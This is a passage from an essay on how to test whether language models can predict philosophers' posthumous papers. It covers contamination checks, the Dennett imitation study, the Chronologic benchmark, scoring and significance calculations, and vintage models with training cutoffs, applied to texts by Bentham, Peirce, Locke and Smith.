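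The supposedly forgotten knowledge can also come back. According to *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have restored it by storing the model's parameters less precisely, a common way to save memory, and by training the model further on related material. They have also recovered deleted facts from the model's internal activity. Further training is a particular risk here, because someone building a model of Rawls might well remove the thesis and then train the model on his published books, which could bring some of the thesis back.

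If unlearning the thesis also damaged the model's understanding of *A Theory of Justice*, a poor score would be weak evidence of how well the original model understood Rawls.

### Commentary escapes all of these checks

All four ways of detecting exposure look for a particular text, but a model can improve on a test without training on any of it. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, gave small models extra training, then had them sort the political statements in the LIAR2 test into six levels of truthfulness. Before the extra training, one model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 15.6 percent, about chance. Training on papers about LIAR2 raised its score to 25.3 percent, and training on the test statements with their answers raised it to 29.9 percent.

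Those papers probably revealed few answers. General news articles and papers on fake news that did not cite the test raised the score almost as much, to 24.3 percent, so much of the gain may have come from familiarity with the subject. Related papers made almost no difference on a set of arithmetic problems. Reviews of a philosopher's manuscript are more likely to reveal answers, because they state what the manuscript argues.

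A search might find no sentences from Rawls's thesis in a model's training data. The model might also be unable to fill in missing words or continue a passage, and might assign the text no unusual probability. A model that passes all these checks could still have learned most of the answers from Cohen and Nagel's newspaper essay.

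## How should a prediction about unseen papers be scored?

Even with a notebook that no model has learned about, either directly or through commentary, an examiner has to decide what counts as predicting it. A model could predict the author's style, position, or argument for that position, and it could easily get one of these right and the others wrong. For example, it might write a solemn paragraph about sin that sounds exactly like the young Rawls but defends merit, which he rejected. Or it might correctly predict that he rejected merit but give a reason he never considered.

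### Style is the easiest target

In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained very small models from scratch, one for each of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Each model was trained on about 643,000 tokens of its author's writing. They held out one book by each author and measured how well each model predicted the words in the held-out books. They repeated this ten times with different books and samples, and every time the model trained on an author predicted that author's held-out book best.

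Nobody would say that these models understood Austen. When the researchers replaced every word except function words such as "the" and "of" with a placeholder, the retrained models still reliably distinguished five of the eight authors. A model trained on Rawls's books would probably predict the words of an unknown Rawls manuscript better than a model trained on another philosopher's, but this would be very weak evidence that it could predict his views.

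Getting the position right doesn't guarantee getting the argument right either. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by humans and models on public debates. In one of its two collections, 29 percent of the models' moves out of a supporting paragraph went straight to a proposal, compared with 12 percent for humans. The models' essays kept nearly the same pattern when the models were told what position to take. The study measured how the essays were organized, not whether they gave the same reasons, so it is only indirect evidence about philosophical arguments. Still, it suggests that examiners should score positions and arguments separately.

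### The Dennett experiment

The best-known attempt to imitate a particular philosopher instead measured whether readers could spot the imitation. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each from the model without discarding any. Readers then tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five answers to each question.

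The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 20 percent, and the researchers had expected 80. Another 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary participants scored close to chance. GPT-3 is now very old, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do, but the design is still worth studying.

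The score depends on the judges as well as the model. A perfect imitation would have reduced the experts to guessing, but so would a poor one if they had known nothing about Dennett, which is presumably why the ordinary participants did so badly. The score also mixes style with content. An answer that stated Dennett's position exactly but in clumsy prose would be easy to spot and count as a failure, while a fluent answer that misstated his position might count as a success.

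On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own, but their choices don't show whether he would have agreed with those answers. Dennett told Vice (*In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*) that most of the machine's answers were pretty good, but that a few were nonsense or got his views obviously wrong. He said he would "sign on to" a few of the best "without further ado."

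Dennett's comments are closer to the score we want than the 51 percent is, because he was judging whether the answers were right and he was the person who would know. The author of posthumous papers can't judge the predictions, so we have to check them against the text.

### Predicting individuals from what we know about them

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested models' knowledge of philosophers' positions more directly. They used 277 professional philosophers' published answers to a 100-question survey on topics such as free will and the existence of God. They gave seven models each philosopher's profile, including areas of specialization and where and when the philosopher earned a PhD, and asked the models to answer as that person.

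The models made philosophers' views too similar. The researchers coded answers from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and calculated the variance for each question. The average was 0.062 for the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the simulated ones, so the real variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as large.

This is less damning than it sounds, because even an ideal forecaster's guesses would vary less than the truth. A profile contains little information about whether someone believes in God, so the forecaster would give similar answers for many philosophers. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, found the same loss of variance when conventional statistical models predicted Taiwanese voters' answers to some survey questions from their answers to others.

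More worryingly, when the models did distinguish between philosophers, they relied on stereotypes. In a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' predictions, the gap averaged 69 points. A model that stereotyped Rawls in this way would predict that he held the views of a typical liberal political philosopher. It would often be right, but it would be wrong about the views that made him unusual.

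The models were worst at questions that depend on personal conviction, such as immortality and arguments for theism, and best at questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether other minds exist. Rawls's thesis is therefore in one of the hardest areas to predict. However, the models in this study had only profiles, while a model of Rawls would have all his books.

The models also failed to reproduce which views go together. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reports this problem in survey research, where a model can predict people's answers well one question at a time and still misrepresent how their attitudes are related. Much of what a historian wants to learn from a philosopher's papers is how the philosopher's views are related.

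Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, came closer to a test on unseen papers. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers, sorted each person's papers by topic, and gave models the papers on earlier topics. They asked the models to reason about the researcher's most recent topic as that person would. Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored the output from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the background, motivation, approach and solution in the real paper's introduction. Their main results cover 100 of the researchers.

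| Model | No papers | Another researcher's papers | Same researcher, earlier topics | Same researcher, same topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.64 | 3.49 | 3.62 | 3.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 3.42 | 3.59 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.41 | 3.19 | 3.33 | 3.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.22 | 2.94 | 3.13 | 3.44 |

Every model did better with no papers than with the researcher's own earlier papers, and better with those than with someone else's. Gu and colleagues emphasize the second comparison, but at least part of that gap comes from the harm done by irrelevant papers. On this measure, the models gained nothing from learning how the researcher had worked before. The earlier papers helped slightly on the five ratings of whether the output matched the researcher's characteristic way of thinking, where GPT-5.1 gained between 0.02 and 0.10 points.

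Three doctoral students also rated 100 outputs for each method. They judged that GPT-5.1, given the earlier papers, had transferred the researcher's way of thinking in 2 percent of cases and had simply imitated past research in 51 percent. The students agreed only moderately with each other, and "way of thinking" is a vague criterion. The recent papers were also public, so some may have been in the models' training data. The study's most useful lesson for a test on posthumous papers is that a control with someone else's writings is too weak on its own. The examiner should also test the model without the thinker's writings or name.

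### Chronologic

The most careful work on scoring comes from *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. The sources include diaries, letters, trial records, textbooks, novels and poems, and the researchers deliberately added books by women and books published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo.

| Task | Questions |
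|---|---|
| Fill in a missing sentence or phrase | 315 |
| Supply a paragraph's missing topic sentence | 44 |
| Write a short passage to fit a subject and setting | 158 |
| Write a line of dialogue for a fictional character | 115 |
| State a fact or define a term | 94 |
| Draw a conclusion from given information | 78 |
| Decline to answer what nobody knew at the time | 62 |

Each question comes with a description of the setting. One question asks how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. The model must answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician, nationalist and historian, would have in 1922. Basu held that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. One of the wrong answers, taken from an 1882 British government report, credits Macaulay.

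Chronologic is meant to test models on social positions, such as "an American fashion writer in the 1870s", rather than on particular people. The question about Basu names him, but the researchers avoided well-known authors, so a model would have to answer mostly from information about Indian nationalists. A good score shows that a model can match kinds of statements to kinds of people. To predict Rawls's views, a model would also have to capture how he differed from people in the same social position.

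The researchers avoided famous authors to reduce the risk of memorization, and they checked for it with a version of Chang and colleagues' missing-name test. They asked four models to fill in a missing name in each of 60 passages from 16 of the books, where nobody could infer the name from the context. The models got 0 of 240 right. That rules out extensive memorization, but the test mainly detects texts that appear many times in training data, so the researchers also gave the models multiple-choice versions. Models that were better at guessing the names in a book were no better at the benchmark's questions about that book. The four models did not include GPT-6 Astra, which later did very well on the benchmark.

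One of the two scoring methods, used with open models, calculates the probability a model assigns to the real answer and to each wrong answer, and counts the most probable as the model's choice. Talkie 1930, a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, scored highest. On the tasks with missing text it chose the real answer 39.5 percent of the time, against 18.2 percent for a Talkie model of the same size trained on web text and 10.8 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model. Some modern models did worse than random guessing. The answers were long enough for style to affect their probability, and modern models assigned a higher probability to modern wording than to the authentic words.

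The other method was to let each model write its own answer. For 520 of the simpler questions, a judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) saw the model's answer next to the historical one without knowing which was which, and the model passed if its answer was at least as good. For the other 346, the judge (Claude Sonnet 5) compared the answer with several references, including at least one authentic answer and between three and seven wrong ones. The researchers turned the wins and losses into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. Each answer has a strength θ, and

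probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

so an answer that is one unit stronger wins about 73 percent of the time. They then converted the strengths into scores, setting the scale so that an authentic answer would average 90 out of 100.

| Model, writing its own answers | Missing text | Passages and dialogue | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930, tuned to follow instructions | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
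| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, given the wrong settings | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

This method ranks the models in nearly the reverse order of the first. Large modern models easily scored highest, even though Talkie was trained on text from the right period. Underwood and colleagues think the methods measure different abilities, and that only the first shows whether a model reflects how likely people in a period were to write something.

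The row with the wrong settings is a control that other tests should copy. The researchers shuffled the descriptions and gave GPT-5.4 the same questions, so it might be answering as someone from another decade or profession. Its score for passages and dialogue fell by about 14 points, which shows that the correct settings helped. But it still scored 54.3, so much of its performance didn't depend on knowing whose perspective to take. A similar control for posthumous papers could tell the model that a notebook by Rawls was by one of his contemporaries.

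The researchers also found that models are much better at recognizing a good answer than at writing one. When they asked reasoning models to choose between the authentic answer and a poor answer the same model had written, the models rejected their own answer 71 to 84 percent of the time. Multiple-choice scores will therefore make a model look better than its own writing would.

Human readers also found the judging difficult. Six readers compared 90 pairs of answers, with two readers for each pair. They agreed with each other 66.7 percent of the time and with the automated ratings 68.9 percent of the time. These figures understate agreement on ordinary pairs, because the researchers had chosen many close ones, but they suggest that a single specialist's opinion of a model's essay is not a reliable score.

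### A plan for posthumous papers

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have run the full test on a named thinker's posthumous papers, though most of the components exist separately. The Dennett experiment used a named philosopher and experts, but no hidden text. Gu and colleagues used named researchers and their later papers, but the papers were public. Chronologic has the best scoring, but it tests social positions. The following plan combines these components.

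Specialists with access to the manuscripts should write the questions before anyone sees a model's answers. They should list the topics the manuscripts discuss and then choose among them at random, because otherwise they will choose the most surprising or most familiar passages. At least two specialists, working separately, should use the text to answer every question, and they should drop any question they disagree on.

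Each question has four options. One is the view in the papers. Another is the view the thinker's published books suggest, so that one of the options matches the persistence baseline's prediction. The other two are the views of contemporaries who discussed the same issue. For the question of why people want excessive wealth, the options could be the answers of the young Rawls, the published Rawls, Reinhold Niebuhr and a Catholic follower of Aquinas. Where the papers agree with the books, the first two options are the same, so a third contemporary's view becomes the fourth option.

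Negating the right answer would make a weaker wrong option than using a passage from another real source. When Underwood and colleagues scored open models by probability on their harder questions, the models rated a negation as more probable than the authentic answer only 17 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for a passage from another real source. The figure was 55 percent for wrong answers written by language models, but perhaps because of their style. One person should therefore rewrite all four options in the same plain prose at about the same length.

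Questions about a thinker's arguments should be separate and should state his position first, so that a model doesn't lose points twice for getting the position wrong. An examiner could tell the model that the young Rawls denied merit partly because everything a person has is a gift, and ask for his other reason. The wrong options would be other people's reasons for the same conclusion.

The examiner should also ask for some short written answers, because recognizing an answer is easier than producing one. Specialists can compare pairs drawn from these answers, summaries of the real text, and summaries of what contemporaries thought, without being told which is which. A Bradley–Terry model can then turn their choices into ratings.

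The model's forecasts should be compared with three others on the same questions. The first is the persistence baseline. The second comes from the same model, given the date and type of document but not the author, and shows how well general knowledge of the period predicts the answers. The third comes from human experts who know the published works but haven't read the papers. A model deserves little credit for answering a question that the experts find easy. If it succeeds where nearly all of them fail, it may have real insight into the thinker, but the examiner should also check again for leakage. Such experts are hard to recruit once a text is famous, since anyone who knows Rawls well probably knows about his thesis, so it is best to collect their forecasts before publication.

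Everyone should give a probability for each option. It is better to ask a model to state its probabilities than to ask it the same question many times and count its answers, as the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests. In that paper, models answered each survey question 50 times as a described person, and they gave the same answer every time for 57 percent of the combinations of person and question.

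A Brier score then measures how far the probabilities were from the truth:

Brier score = sum over the four options of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| 70% on the correct option, 10% on each of the others | 0.12 |
| 25% on every option | 0.75 |
| 70% on a wrong option, 10% on each of the others | 1.32 |
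| 100% on a wrong option | 2.00 |

Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate. The examiner should also give the persistence baseline a probability that matches how often it is right. Suppose it is right on 60 percent of questions. If it puts 100 percent on its answer, its average score will be 0.80, which is worse than giving every option 25 percent. If it puts 60 percent on its answer and divides the rest equally, its average will be 0.59. A model that scored 0.70 would beat the first version and lose to the second. The examiner could estimate the right percentage from papers by the same thinker that surfaced earlier.

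### How many questions must a model get right?

Take a test with 40 four-option questions, and count only whether the model's most probable option is correct. A model that guesses will get 10 right on average, but it will sometimes be lucky. The probability that it gets at least k right is

P(at least k) = sum from j = k to 40 of C(40, j) × 0.25^j × 0.75^(40 − j)

where C(40, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions from 40. This comes to 5.4 percent for 15 correct answers and 2.6 percent for 16. By the usual standard, under which a result counts if luck would produce it less than 5 percent of the time, a model must get 16 right to beat chance.

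Beating chance is a very low bar. If the thinker's unseen papers agree with the published books on 24 of the questions, a model could get those 24 right by repeating the books. It would score far above chance without predicting anything new.

To compare a model with the persistence baseline, we can ignore the questions on which both are right or both are wrong. The rest are wins, where only the model is right, and losses, where only the baseline is. If the model were really no better than the baseline, each of these questions would be equally likely to be a win or a loss, like a coin toss. With a baseline of 24, the model needs these results:

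| Losses | Wins needed | Model's total out of 40 | Probability of at least this many wins by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 29 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 9 | 31 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 12 | 32 | 3.8% |

A model needs about 30 correct answers to show that it is better than the baseline, nearly twice as many as it needs to beat chance. It can gain on the baseline only on questions where the thinker's papers differ from the books, so it has to work out both that they differ and how. Contradicting the books every time won't work, because the model would miss all 24 questions on which the books and papers agree.

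The baseline can also be too good for the test to work. If it gets 36 of the 40 questions right, even a perfect model has only four wins and no losses, which luck would produce 6.3 percent of the time, so no model could pass. Much of Wittgenstein's Nachlass would probably have this problem because he repeated himself so often. The examiner should therefore calculate the baseline's score before testing any models and, if the score is very high, look for another text or write more questions.

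Forty questions may be too few. A model that beats the baseline on 20 percent of questions and loses to it on 5 percent is clearly better, but its expected result on 40 questions is eight wins and two losses. The probability of doing at least that well by chance is 5.5 percent, which just misses the 5 percent standard. On 100 questions, the same rates give 20 wins and 5 losses, and the probability falls to about 1 in 500.

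These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about one manuscript usually aren't. With Rawls's thesis, a model might answer ten questions correctly just by guessing from the title that he had been a believer. Ten questions on each of ten philosophers' papers would be much better evidence than a hundred questions on one notebook, provided the examiner can find ten sets of papers that the model hasn't seen.

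## Can a model trained only on old text give a clean test?

A model whose training data stop in 1930 cannot have learned anything from later commentary, such as a 2009 newspaper essay.

In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed training models on text up to a chosen date, such as 2019, 1900 or 200 AD. He mainly wanted to test forecasting and invention, for example whether a model trained on text up to 1600 could arrive at Newton's laws. Historians want such models to avoid hindsight. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that a scholar of the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed, and that training on modern text gives a model the same hindsight.

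Posthumous papers used as a test need to surface, but not to be written, after the model's training cutoff. The test is fairer if they were written before the cutoff, because they then can't depend on books or events missing from the training data.

Evans accepts that some hindsight will always get into the training data, because there is "a shadow of the future on past data". Libraries have kept and scanned the books that later generations cared about, so a philosopher who became famous after 1930 may take up more of a vintage model's training data than a reader in 1930 would have expected. But the model learns nothing from this about what the philosopher left unpublished.

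### The models that exist

| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |

Talkie is the vintage model that did well on part of the Chronologic benchmark. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe training it on English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The training text stops at the end of 1930 because later works were still under copyright in the United States. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, almost entirely from books in Harvard's library. The figures for Ranke-4B, a family of models from Göttlich's group in Zurich, come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about models trained on Polish text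 from before 1918.

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed talkie among the largest vintage models, and no larger one seems to have come out by early December.

Models with later cutoffs exist, but they are smaller. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions ChronoGPT, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. The models for 2001 to 2005 would have the right dates for Rawls's undergraduate thesis. However, such series are mostly meant for financial forecasting, and Luo and colleagues report that the largest model in any of them has 4 billion parameters. An examiner would first have to check whether the model had learned anything about *A Theory of Justice*. Another series runs up to 1963, a promising cutoff for Wittgenstein, but its models have only 110 million parameters and were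 trained on newspapers, which seldom discussed the *Philosophical Investigations*.

### How later text gets in

Later text can get into a vintage model's training data, as Levine and colleagues show in the same post that calls such models "contamination-free by construction". Talkie correctly identified the US president of 1936 and could name some of the laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its developers had filtered the training data with a program trained to recognize documents containing anachronistic phrases, but some of these documents got through.

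They give two likely causes. Some modern documents carry the wrong date, and some old books include a later editor's introduction or footnotes. The second is more worrying for a test on posthumous papers, because a reprint of Locke's *Two Treatises* might be filed under 1690 but open with an essay on Locke's unpublished manuscripts. The books most useful for teaching a model about a philosopher are therefore also the most likely to reveal what is in the papers used to test it.

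Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to how the library's catalogue dates serials. The catalogue gives a book's year of printing, but for a journal or annual report it may give the year the series began. TypewriterLM dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, five years after the model's cutoff, and the researchers found a description of the event in a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the likely source was the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. Philosophy journals could cause the same problem. *Mind* was founded in 1876, so if the scans included later volumes, the catalogue could have dated a 1935 review to 1876.

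The Zurich group is more cautious about dates. In a Hacker News discussion of the risk of leaks (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025), DGoettlich, who works on Ranke-4B, explained that the group drops documents of doubtful date and uses the latest date when a document has several. During training, the group also checks that the model is learning facts from before the cutoff and not from after it.

Transcription can add modern facts to an old page. A program has to read every text from before 1930 off paper, and traditional programs make many mistakes. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer programs that use language models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

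Modern influence can also leak in when developers teach the model to answer questions. After its main training, a model can only continue a text. Developers usually turn it into a chatbot by training it further on modern examples of questions and answers. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers and trained talkie to get higher ratings, and they finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this shaped talkie's behavior anachronistically; for example, an earlier version spoke in listicles after the training.

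Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this with a vocabulary rule. Each example answer had to come from a passage printed before 1913 and could use only words in that passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected every answer that broke the rule. They made 1,000 examples this way, using questions that Claude Opus wrote and people reviewed. They then trained TypewriterLM to write questions, which gave them another 287,860 question-and-answer pairs. They also removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from the main training data, and built the model's list of tokens from old text alone.

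An examiner can avoid the problem by using the model as it was before this extra training. Instead of asking a question, the examiner gives the model an unfinished sentence and compares the probabilities it assigns to several endings. This method also produced the best results when Underwood and colleagues tested vintage models.

### Testing the cutoff

To look for leaks, Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They measured how improbable each model rated a short description of each event with its year:

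bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

A higher figure means the text was less expected. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. At those averages, a 100-byte description of a later event is more than 60 billion times less probable than one of an earlier event. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, scored roughly the same across the decades.

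The rise shows that TypewriterLM's training data contain much less about the years after 1913, but the data could still include some information about them. So the researchers also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. The table shows how often a model added at least one correct detail to the description in the question.

| Model, tuned to answer questions | Cutoff | Earlier events (%) | Later events (%) |
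|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The low rates in the right-hand column are weaker evidence of clean training data than they look, because a model that recalls little will also leak little. Talkie's 0.9 percent is about nine events, and TypewriterLM's 0.6 percent is about seven. TypewriterLM failed on four-fifths of the events it should have learned about, so it would presumably fail on most of the leaked ones too. If it recalls leaked events as often as the ones it should have learned about, its training data cover about 3 percent of the later events (0.6 divided by 0.203). TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score is almost no evidence of clean data, because the model could hardly recall anything.

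These are also famous events, and an examiner would care more about a book review in *Mind*. Luo and colleagues have released their training data, so anyone using TypewriterLM can search it for the philosopher's name. A few stray reviews would probably do little harm. Models seem to learn a fact only after training on hundreds of varied statements of it, and the text that a filter missed is unlikely to contain that many about an obscure manuscript.

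### Why Kant's last work fails

Immanuel Kant spent his final years on a book, which he never finished, about how to get from the basic principles of natural science to physics. The notes, now called the *Opus postumum*, also contain thoughts about God and the self. The standard German edition appeared in 1936 and 1938, and the English translation in 1993. Judging by those dates, the notes would be a clean test for talkie.

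Rudolf Reicke published large parts of Kant's *Opus postumum* in a Königsberg monthly between 1882 and 1884, and another selection appeared as a book in 1888. Erich Adickes wrote a long study of the manuscript in 1920. In English, Norman Kemp Smith added an appendix on it to the 1923 edition of his commentary on the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Hans Vaihinger's *The Philosophy of "As If"*, translated into English in 1924, quotes the late notes at length to argue that Kant thought of God as a useful fiction. Anyone who asked talkie about Kant's late view of God would therefore be asking about something English readers could already look up in Vaihinger.

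Only a cutoff before 1882 would exclude Reicke's text, and even that might not be early enough, because people who had dined with Kant described the manuscript in print in 1804. TimeCapsuleLLM is the only model in the table with a cutoff before 1882. Its developers trained it on texts from London, and it recalled one event in 200.

A search for when a text first surfaced should therefore cover journals, biographies, auction catalogues, the prefaces of earlier editions and the writings of anyone known to have borrowed the papers, in every language the scholars used.

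### Texts that might work

The table gives the results of that search for some candidates, assuming a model with a 1930 cutoff. Every author except Wittgenstein wrote mainly in English, and most published a lot in their lifetimes.

| Text | Written | First published | What readers could learn earlier | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Peirce, Harvard lectures on pragmatism | 1903 | 1934 | A printed syllabus for other lectures that year; letters quoted in 1923 | Good, with some questions removed |
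| Jeremy Bentham on sexual morality | About 1785 and the 1810s | Extracts in 1931; much more in 1978 and 2014 | Very little | Good |
| John Locke, *Essays on the Law of Nature* | Early 1660s | 1954 | Apparently very little | Good, but the baseline may be strong |
| John Locke, two tracts on government | 1660–62 | 1961 | Extracts in a biography of 1829 | Doubtful |
| Adam Smith, second set of notes on his jurisprudence lectures | 1762–63 | 1978 | A similar set of notes, published in 1896 | Contaminated |
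| Adam Smith, notes on his rhetoric lectures | 1762–63 | 1963 | Ideas borrowed in a book of 1783 | Doubtful |
| Ludwig Wittgenstein, *Philosophical Remarks* | 1929–30 | 1964 | Very little | Clean, but the model has one short book to learn from |

Bentham is the most attractive case. He founded modern utilitarianism, the theory that we should judge acts and laws by how much happiness they produce. In an essay of about 1785, he applied the theory to sex between men, then a capital crime in England. He considered the harms people blamed on it, such as weakening the nation, reducing the population and leaving women without husbands, and concluded that none justified punishment. He did not dare to publish this, and John Bowring, who edited his collected works after his death, left the subject out.

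Bentham's published books contain his general principle but almost nothing about this case, so the persistence baseline would often produce no answer. Predictions based on other writers of the time would be wrong. William Blackstone defended the death penalty for the act, and even reformers such as Montesquieu and Voltaire, who objected to the savage punishments, assumed it was a vice. A model would therefore fail if it merely reflected eighteenth-century opinion, but might succeed if it had learned to reason from Bentham's principle.

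The dates need some care even here, because C. K. Ogden printed the first extracts in 1931, a year after talkie's cutoff. Since talkie has information about the United Nations, its training data could easily include text from 1931. TypewriterLM's cutoff is eighteen years before Ogden's extracts, and its training data come from books like Bentham's collected works of 1838–43. An examiner should still check Élie Halévy's history of Bentham's movement, published in French from 1901, because Halévy worked through the manuscripts.

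Peirce, the American philosopher who founded pragmatism, died in 1914 and left a huge mass of papers to be sorted at Harvard. Before an edition began to appear in 1931, readers had dozens of his articles, mostly in magazines and journals, which suits talkie's training data better than TypewriterLM's. William James, who had arranged Peirce's 1903 lectures, mentioned Peirce's lecturing in a 1907 book, but mainly to say that it was brilliant and hard to follow.

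It is still easy to choose a question whose answer was already in print. In the Harvard lectures, Peirce makes logic depend on ethics, which few readers of his early articles would have expected, but he also had this claim printed in a 1903 pamphlet for people attending his other lectures in Boston. The pamphlet had a small print run and may not be in any model's training data, but the examiner should still drop the question or score it separately. A safer question concerns the last Harvard lecture, where Peirce says that pragmatism is really about the logic of abduction, his name for forming a hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. His published articles discuss both subjects but don't seem to equate them in this way.

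Locke's two tracts of 1660–62 would make a more interesting test than his *Essays on the Law of Nature*, but a less clean one. In the tracts, Locke argued that the government may impose forms of worship on people, a view he later opposed in *A Letter Concerning Toleration*. The persistence baseline would get this badly wrong, as it did with Rawls on the social contract. The test is less clean because Lord King's 1829 biography printed a passage in which the young Locke declares his reverence for authority. The *Essays* are less likely to have leaked into old training text. They are in Latin, so an examiner could not score an English model on their wording, but could still ask what they argue. In them Locke denies that we are born knowing the moral law, and he says much the same in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, so many of the questions would not separate a good model from the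 baseline.

Smith's jurisprudence lectures, like much of Wittgenstein's Nachlass, fail as a clean test because similar material was already in print. One student's notes came to light in 1895, and Edwin Cannan published them the next year. A second, fuller set, found in 1958, covers lectures from the year before those in the first, but Smith gave more or less the same course both years. A model trained on Cannan's edition could predict much of the second set by repeating the first. Notes on Smith's rhetoric lectures were also found in 1958, and no similar set had been published before. But Hugh Blair, whose own lectures on rhetoric became a standard textbook, acknowledged taking some ideas from a manuscript Smith had lent him, and Smith himself had published the substance of one lecture in 1761.

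### Asking the question

The examiner could use Bentham's essay to test a version of TypewriterLM that can only continue text. The examiner would begin a sentence in the style of the period, "Mr. Bentham, considering this offence between consenting adults, held that the law ought to", and write four endings for it. One would give Bentham's view and the other three would give the views of his contemporaries, all in equally plain period prose.

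The raw probabilities could be misleading, because a model trained on old books may give "punish them with death" a high probability after almost any legal sentence. The examiner can correct for this by running the same sentence again with "an English writer on law" in place of Bentham's name and subtracting:

effect of the name = log P(ending | Bentham) − log P(ending | an English writer on law)

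Suppose the model gives the death penalty a probability of 50 percent and Bentham's real view 10 percent when the writer is anonymous, and 40 and 25 percent when the sentence names Bentham. The name makes the right answer two and a half times as probable, which would be a sign that the model had learned something about Bentham in particular. The prediction would still fail, because the model's top choice is wrong. Researchers should report the two results separately.

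### What a weak model can show

All these models are far weaker than current ones. The HellaSwag test measures how often a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a description of an everyday activity. Luo and colleagues report 49.8 percent for talkie and 36.1 for TypewriterLM, where guessing would give 25. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019 with about an eighth of talkie's parameters, got 48.8. Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, got 65.9.

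Part of the gap comes from the test's modern topics and wording. When the researchers removed modern topics and rewrote the descriptions in older prose, for example by changing cookies to biscuits baked at the hearth, talkie scored 52.3 percent and Qwen3-4B fell to 54.0. Levine and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared talkie with a "modern twin", which had the same design and used the same amount of computation but was trained on web text. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but about half of its lead disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

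Choosing a sensible ending to a story about biscuits is much easier than working out what Bentham would say about a capital crime. A current model can reason at length before it answers, checking the principle against one supposed harm after another, but talkie cannot reliably do anything like that. If talkie failed to predict Bentham's essay, his books might not contain enough to predict it from, or talkie might simply not have understood them.

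The examiner can partly separate these by asking the same kind of question about views that Bentham did publish. If a model got 70 percent of those questions right but only 30 percent of the questions on the essay, it would have learned Bentham's positions without being able to extend them. If it got 30 percent right on both, we would learn about the model's size and nothing about Bentham. I expect TypewriterLM would often do poorly on both.

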